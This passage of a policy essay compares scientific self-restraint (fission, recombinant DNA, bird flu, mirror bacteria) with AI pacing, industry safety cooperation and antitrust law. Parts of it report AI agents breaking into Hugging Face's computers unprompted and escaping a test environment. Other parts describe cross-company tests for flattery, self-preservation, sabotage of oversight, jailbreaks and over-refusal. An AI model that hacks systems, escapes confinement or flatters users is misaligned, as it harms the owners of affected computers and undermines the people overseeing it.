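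US limits on China's access to chips reduce the risk that joint research helps China catch up, because a Chinese team that learns a new method still needs chips to use it at scale. This could make American officials more willing to share ideas. But the same limits hinder joint experiments on large models. If Chinese scientists wanted to use a shared research cluster abroad, the United States might have to exempt the project, and officials would have to distinguish safety experiments from capability experiments.

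Work on protocols avoids this problem because it needs no advanced chips. Some verification research could also start on small or older systems, provided that its methods later work on large ones. Joint safety experiments on the most capable models would be much harder to arrange, because they need scarce chips and access to models that neither country wants the other to study closely.

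## Restraint agreed among scientists

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back work they considered dangerous without waiting for a treaty or law. Physicists tried this with nuclear fission in 1939, and biologists have since tried it with recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror bacteria. The physicists' attempt failed within weeks, but the pause on recombinant DNA held everywhere until the biologists ended it.

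### Nuclear fission

A uranium nucleus hit by a neutron can split and release energy. If it also releases more than one neutron, these can split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction can drive a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since the mid-1930s. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science.

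In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that German chemists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming it would work.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the other main competitor, but said only that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

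The real proposal reached Paris at the end of March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until publication was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay his own papers, and two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

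Joliot's group refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his colleagues expected somebody else to publish if they didn't. Losing the credit might also have cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. As far as they knew, the request came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A press release had also wrongly reported that a team in Washington had made the same discovery.

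On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. This was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because one group's decision to publish undid the restraint of all the others.

Szilard's plan failed even though it depended on very few people. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment, but both believed laboratories everywhere were working on it. If the French had known they had only one competitor, and had trusted it to wait, they would have had much less to lose by waiting.

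Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, with no help from the American government. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that physicists might censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the measurement secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and tried to use a rare form of hydrogen, but they could never get enough of it.

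In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't noticed their work's connection with fission. Other scientists protested, and their protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a review system. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which approved the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones only to a small group. Authors could expect their papers to be published eventually, with the original date. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, with no government involvement.

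Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He needed the agreement of only one country's journals, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. He also wrote his letters as France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The restraint lasted, and after Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium, the details stayed out of print until the end of the war (Inference, 2021). But secrecy on this scale is hard to hide, and Soviet physicists guessed that there was an American programme when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

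### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the combined DNA into live bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment on hold.

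A year later, new methods made such experiments much easier. Biologists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and a small group of well-known colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of experiment until an international conference had assessed them. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

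About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. Most were scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They concluded that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) sets out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. It also lists experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning the genes for toxins. The scientists wanted strict rules at first and looser ones later if experience showed less danger.

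No funder enforced any restrictions until July 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the advice into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. The NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, so most American biologists had little choice but to comply. For riskier work, the guidelines required bacteria weakened so that on average only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

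Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied the episode as a possible model for AI safety. She reports that companies kept to the guidelines more strictly than most universities did, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. Fear also helped the scientists reach agreement. On the last night, a law professor told them what they might owe if their experiments hurt anyone, and they agreed on recommendations the next day. Many also expected the government to regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves.

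### How much Asilomar achieved

Some scholars think scientists overrate Asilomar. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) calls it a "near-mythic" model of science governing itself. He argues that self-governance wins scientists some freedom in the short run but has eventually made the public distrust them.

The episode is also a weak test of whether restraint prevents disasters, because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Biologists relaxed the rules within a few years. Grace doubts that the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real, since the weakened bacteria survived better than their designers believed. She imagines organisms that escape about once a month and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm if the organisms caused a stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by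 about a month.

The people who judged the risk also wanted to continue the research. Berg and others noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, said he would probably have talked himself out of his worries if they had concerned his own work. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and few outside experts took part. Two leading researchers in the field said the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some participants were afraid to vote for what they believed.

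These criticisms concern the quality of the decision more than the pause itself. Asilomar is good evidence that respected scientists can get a whole field to stop some experiments for seven months. Nobody asked them to stop profitable work for ten years, so it provides little evidence that they could.

### Bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each created a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier's version needed only five to nine mutations. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details because terrorists might use them. It later unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and also approved Fouchier's, though 6 of its 18 members still opposed printing some of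 his details. The journals published both papers in full in 2012.

In January 2012, before those papers appeared, leading flu researchers announced a pause on such experiments. It was supposed to last 60 days but lasted a year. Only four or five groups were doing this work, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, so almost everyone who could have broken the pause had helped declare it.

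The same researchers decided when to end the pause. In January 2013, 40 of them declared that it had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others (CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). The United States and Japan were still working on their rules. Asked why the group hadn't waited for the United States, Fouchier replied, "If this had been the Netherlands, would the U.S. wait?" He planned to restart the part of his work that didn't depend on American funding within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait.

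Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. In an editorial, *Nature*'s editors also regretted the lack of such an assessment. Kawaoka answered that the benefits outweighed the risks, since the work could show which mutations to look for in wild viruses. He may have been right, but the researchers had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

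The U.S. government imposed the next pause. In October 2014, after a series of safety incidents in its own laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It planned for the pause to last less than a year (U.S. Government, 2014), but the pause continued until December 2017, when officials replaced it with a system for reviewing proposals one at a time.

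Even a government pause had gaps. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, the government stopped relevant work under existing contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. It had no direct control over research funded by other countries or private donors.

American policy has since become much stricter. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Any institution that receives federal money for life sciences must also report its privately funded work of this kind every year. But stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation,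 according to the policy, and the current rules don't ban purely computational work, such as using software to design new biological agents.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* explains that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might therefore not recognise it.

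The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Slides published by the National Academies go further and oppose funding for research into the key technologies that would make them possible. At another Asilomar meeting, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody with mirror life as a long-term goal, but they still think self-restraint isn't enough and want governments to act.

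AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, reports one critic's view that the group's analysis said too little about how the immune system might respond and how many drugs could treat an infection. The slides respond that drugs would be very hard to distribute worldwide during a pandemic and could not plausibly protect whole ecosystems.

During 2026 the warning began to influence policy. In March the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. According to BBC Science Focus, laboratories have made mirror enzymes that can copy mirrored genetic material but cannot yet make a complete mirror cell. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described some scientists as pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

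In July, the United States banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote to its policy on dangerous research. Federal agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The ban covers only federal money, so a private laboratory or another country could still create the organisms.

This restraint has required little sacrifice from scientists so far, because nobody has to abandon a career or a product. That will change if research on mirror molecules, which may have medical uses, brings scientists close to making a working mirror cell. They will then have to decide which steps towards a cell to forbid, much as AI safety funders have to decide which methods count as capability research.

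### GPT-2 and publication norms in AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company released a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It then released larger versions in stages over nine months while watching for misuse.

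In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released their own model of the same size. They estimated that anyone could do the same with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released its full model in November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

As with Asilomar, the feared harm did not occur, so the episode can't show whether caution would have helped against a dangerous model. Training a model of today's frontier size costs far more than $50,000, so a developer that holds back has rather more time.

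AI researchers have also tried to encourage caution through publishing rules. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on the possible harms of their work. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Such a requirement may make authors think, but they meet it after doing the research, and often after posting the paper online. Breit's committee read papers before anybody else could, but no AI conference or journal has that control, because researchers can post papers and code online without asking an editor.

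### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the developers didn't agree to one quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

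No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government ordered one. Musk himself founded a competing company, xAI, the same year. The letter drew a lot of attention to the risks, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to later policy.

Berg's letter had asked for a similar pause and got it. The difference probably has more to do with who signed than with how dangerous people thought the work was. Berg and his colleagues were leading researchers in the field and were giving up experiments of their own, whereas most signatories of the AI letter had no large training run to cancel. Berg's group also kept its list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and planned a conference to decide when the pause should end. The AI letter proposed that laboratories use the six months to develop shared safety rules but did not name a body to decide whether the rules were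 good enough.

A six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would also have affected developers unequally. OpenAI had already reached that level and would have had to stop advancing, while its rivals could have spent the six months catching up. No laboratory risked losing a market by joining the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments.

### Company secrecy

AI companies now withhold a lot of research, mostly for their own reasons. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategically important, and had become more reluctant to publish results that showed its Gemini models performing worse than others.

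Secrecy may slow the spread of capability research, though it didn't stop outsiders from reproducing AlphaFold 2 or OpenAI's o1 within months. It also hides safety research. If a company discovers that its method for monitoring AI agents misses one attack in five and says nothing, it avoids bad publicity, but its rivals may rely on the same method. A six-month embargo also matters more when new models come out every few months, because by the time the finding is published, it may describe a model people no longer use.

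Breit's system did less damage of this kind. It was meant to keep results from hostile governments, and physicists who needed a sensitive paper could often still read it. Authors also kept their claim to have been first. AI developers could copy both features by sharing safety findings with each other and with government testers, and by depositing a dated copy of anything too dangerous to publish. Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since a researcher without a reputation loses the most by not publishing.

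Somebody would still have to decide which results are dangerous, and authors are not always the best judges. The Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without realising that it was one. An AI researcher could likewise publish an interpretability method without seeing that it also makes training cheaper.

### How AI compares

The table compares AI with the earlier cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

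| Case | Groups able to do the work | Cost of holding back | Visibility of a breach | Control of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two on the key experiment | Credit and money for nuclear power | High once a group published | No common funder |
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, growing quickly | Seven months' delay | Moderate, through papers and colleagues | NIH paid for most of it |
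| Bird flu | Four or five | A year's delay | Moderate, in a very small field | NIH was the largest funder |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Low so far | Uncertain | Public funders can refuse, private ones may not |
| Frontier AI | A handful, with followers months behind | Revenue, investors and market position | High for releases, low for work inside companies | Mostly companies and investors |

Whether restraint holds depends only partly on the number of groups involved. Frontier AI developers are about as few as the flu laboratories were, but the fission pact failed with only two essential members, because neither was confident that the other would wait. The pause on recombinant DNA research involved many more laboratories and held, because a short delay was only a small setback for each of them.

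AI differs most from the biological cases in how much researchers give up by abstaining. Berg believed that people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA once it promised to make money, and he advised publicly funded scientists to win public support before companies became involved. It is too late for that in AI, where companies are already involved. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, also suspected that an agreement like Asilomar would be harder to reach today because competition is fiercer. But biotechnology companies did follow the guidelines, so commercial research and restraint are compatible if the rules let companies keep working.

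In every case, violations can be hard to detect. A biologist could have broken the 1974 pause in private, but would have gained little without publishing. An AI company, however, can profit from a new training method for years without describing it to anyone. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. This could make violations easier to discover, but it would help less if the organism had already escaped.

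Efforts to reduce AI risk have gained more prominent scientific support since Grace made her comparison. In 2015, AI researchers rarely led these efforts, whereas many of the biologists who called for the 1974 pause were among the best known in their field. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI scientists, now warn about AI publicly. Neither runs a frontier developer, though, so they can do little to pause development themselves. AI also differs from mirror life in that several companies openly intend to build what the scientists are warning about.

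Control of funding may be the largest difference. Suppose that 100 laboratories each have a 2% chance of causing an accident in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If a public funder pays for 90 of the laboratories and its rules make those 90 safe, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If it pays for only ten, the same rules reduce the chance only to about 84%.

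Research councils can set conditions for university AI researchers, but the most powerful systems come from companies that don't need their grants. A government can extend its influence beyond the work it funds. Under the 2026 American policy on dangerous biology, an institution that takes federal money also has to report some of its private work. The equivalent for AI would be a condition on government contracts, which would work only on developers that value those contracts more than the work they would have to give up.

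## Agreements between AI companies and the limits set by competition law

AI companies can cooperate on safety in three main ways: sharing what they learn about dangers, testing each other's models, and agreeing on how fast to make their models more capable. American companies have shared information about dangers for several years, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025. No companies have published an agreement on pace, and American competition law may forbid one.

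### Exchanging safety findings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats from people who try to misuse models, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

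If one company discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets past its filter for questions about biological weapons, the same phrasing may well work on its rivals' models. Warning them the same day lets them block it before many people learn of it. The company loses almost nothing by warning them, and it can expect similar warnings in return.

A closed exchange also reduces free-riding, because members can exclude a company that never contributes. But a company outside the forum, such as one that releases open-weight models, may never hear about the trick and so remain unprotected. Publishing the trick would reach everyone, including attackers, so a closed exchange is probably better for this kind of finding. Publication is usually the better choice for improved methods of testing models.

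Outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that his company had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this with how competing aviation companies have worked together on safety for decades. His statement is evidence that the companies were talking, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a model as a result.

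### The tests of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results in August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations where a model could misbehave. It looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and sabotage of human oversight. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped simulated users with harmful projects, including making drugs and biological weapons. Except for o3, every model from both companies had some tendency to flatter.

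OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed developers' instructions well when users' requests conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which behaviour is safer depends on whether a wrong answer harms the user more than no answer.

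A competitor is in some ways an ideal tester, since it has the skill to find faults and no wish to hide them. But it may also be lenient, because the other company is testing its models at the same time and could retaliate. The models in the 2025 exercise were already on sale, so neither company had much to lose. The exercise therefore doesn't show that a company would let a competitor publish findings that could ruin a launch.

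Commercial rivalry soon interfered with cooperation. Around the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude and accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of use, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

Testing a rival's model before release would be more useful than testing it afterwards, because the developer could still fix what the tester found. But the tester would also learn what its rival was about to sell and roughly when. Companies could avoid this by having an outside evaluator run the tests, or by keeping the staff who test a rival's model away from those who plan their own products.

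### Anthropic changes its promise to pause

A company can also promise to limit its own capability work. Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more dangerous. Under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

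The usual reason for such exceptions is that a less careful rival would otherwise develop the same capabilities first. But a rule with this exception stops requiring a pause when the race is closest, as it was between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in February 2026. If all three companies had followed the same rule, probably none of them would have had to pause, however bad its safeguards were. Each would have needed an assurance about the others before pausing.

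### Amodei's proposal

In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for control over the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers it along with a second open letter, on the importance of open-weight models. Many supporters of open-weight models fear that limits on the most capable systems would leave a few companies in charge of the technology.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applied the idea of differential technological development to his own industry on 12 September. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that spending more on safety is no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

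The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's two reasons for pacing development. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could make progress much faster. The second is that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, without being told to. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved like this could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

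His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
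- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

In models of an AI race, companies can hold back together only if each can see what the others are doing. Evaluators embedded in the companies could provide this information, but they would have to be careful about what they passed on. If an evaluator told OpenAI how far along Anthropic's next model was, it would reveal a trade secret and might help the two companies collude. It could instead report only whether each company had kept to the agreed limit.

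Amodei wasn't asking anyone to stop training models, and he admitted that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's help. He returned to this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Part 2* proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. It argues against treating the risk from AI as a fixed probability, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

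### What the other companies agreed to

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), also endorsed the essay, but his version of pacing was much weaker. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does little about systems that escape during testing or help build their successors, the two things that had changed Amodei's mind.

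Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Trump and Chinese state media rejected a slowdown outright.

Two companies promised to admit evaluators, which was the most definite outcome of the exchange. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. None of the replies included a figure for how much a company would slow down or a date by which it would start.

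The slowdowns so far have been decisions by single companies. In late September, for example, OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune. A company has a reason to pause after its own accident whatever its rivals do, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would keep to a joint limit.

### The White House Accord

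On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes much of the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

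The signatories promise four layers of control over their models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems on their own. They also promise to meet to set standards and best practices. Axios summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord does not limit the pace of development, and it starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

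Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a statement the White House published after the meeting.

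| Promise of September 2026 | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

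These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, because by February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. Finding out how good the auditor is will be harder. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government hasn't appointed a common auditor or chosen a testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass audits whose standards differ as much as those of the two testers in the earlier example, where the failure rates were 10% and 65%.

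Each company also chooses its auditor and, presumably, pays it. If The American Conservative's figure is right, Accenture will earn an average of $200 million a year from Anthropic, which would give it a reason not to upset Anthropic. The same conflict of interest exists in financial auditing, and governments have responded by regulating auditors.

The signatories agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). A shared standard would solve part of the problem, but direct competitors would then be jointly deciding what a model must do before anyone can sell it, which is a matter for competition law.

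### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

The main American law on agreements between competitors is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It leaves each company free to decide for itself how fast to work, so Anthropic would break no competition law by delaying a model for six months because its managers were worried. Anthropic and OpenAI might break the law if they agreed that both would delay.

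An agreement doesn't have to be written down. A court can infer one from what companies say and do, but similar behaviour alone isn't enough, since rivals often react in the same way to the same event. For example, two companies that both paused after the Hugging Face attack might each have reacted to the news independently.

An agreement among competitors to produce less usually harms customers, who pay more or get worse products. Suppose several companies would have released better models in January without raising prices, and the improvement would be worth $6 a month to each of 10 million subscribers. If the companies agree to wait until July, the subscribers lose 6 months × $6 × 10 million = $360 million. Successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so the companies could owe $1.08 billion.

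Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal without asking why the companies made them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. An agreement not to release a model until it passes a particular safety test might survive under this rule, since customers may buy more of a product they trust. An agreement simply to release one new model a year instead of two would be much harder to defend.

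Preventing a catastrophe isn't a benefit to competition, so a court might refuse to count it in favor of an agreement between AI companies. Suppose the six-month delay also reduced the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $1 billion on average, far more than the subscribers lost.

The Supreme Court decided a similar question in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price for contracts, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that competitors can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The expert adds that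 if safety could excuse such harm, other industries would soon ask for exceptions to serve their own social aims.

### Lawsuits over slowing down and over not slowing down

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies' agreement to slow down was made largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

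According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Competition law generally protects such requests, even when rivals make them together. If Congress then required the companies to slow AI development, they wouldn't need an agreement with each other to do so.

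The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. The public replies contain general support and a promise about evaluators, and Musk said that research was unlikely to slow. Private messages between the companies could still reveal one. The obvious place to look is the weeks of joint safety work that Lehane mentioned, though companies can discuss safety without agreeing to slow down.

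So far the court has dealt with preliminary questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That decision concerns who will defend the case together and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

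By contrast, four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a California state court on 12 November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's computers, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the non-profits won, the companies would have to stop under a court order, which would carry less antitrust risk than agreeing with each other to stop.

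### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei suggested that the government could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, most officials who have commented also doubt that one is necessary.

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, thinks the existing rules allow enough cooperation and has invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, suspects the companies' motives and says that regulation combined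 with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

Woodward alluded to a policy statement on cybersecurity that his department and the FTC issued in April 2014. Companies worried at the time that warning each other about hackers might look like collusion. The two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Such information includes the signs of a particular attack and the measures that stop it, but not prices, output, costs, customers or business plans.

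Much of what AI companies want to exchange fits the description in the 2014 statement. A jailbreak resembles a software vulnerability, and a report that somebody is using fake accounts to ask about nerve agents resembles a warning about a hacker. The statement doesn't settle whether rivals may discuss how fast to develop models, how capable to make them or when to release them, because these are decisions about output and products. It therefore helps companies less as they get closer to what Amodei calls pacing.

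The guidance also gives limited protection even where it applies, because the agencies can promise only how they will use their own powers. Subscribers and state governments can still sue, and a judge may find the agencies' view persuasive but isn't bound by it. In 2015 Congress gave companies a legal exemption for sharing information on cyber threats, which suggests that lawmakers then thought guidance wasn't enough.

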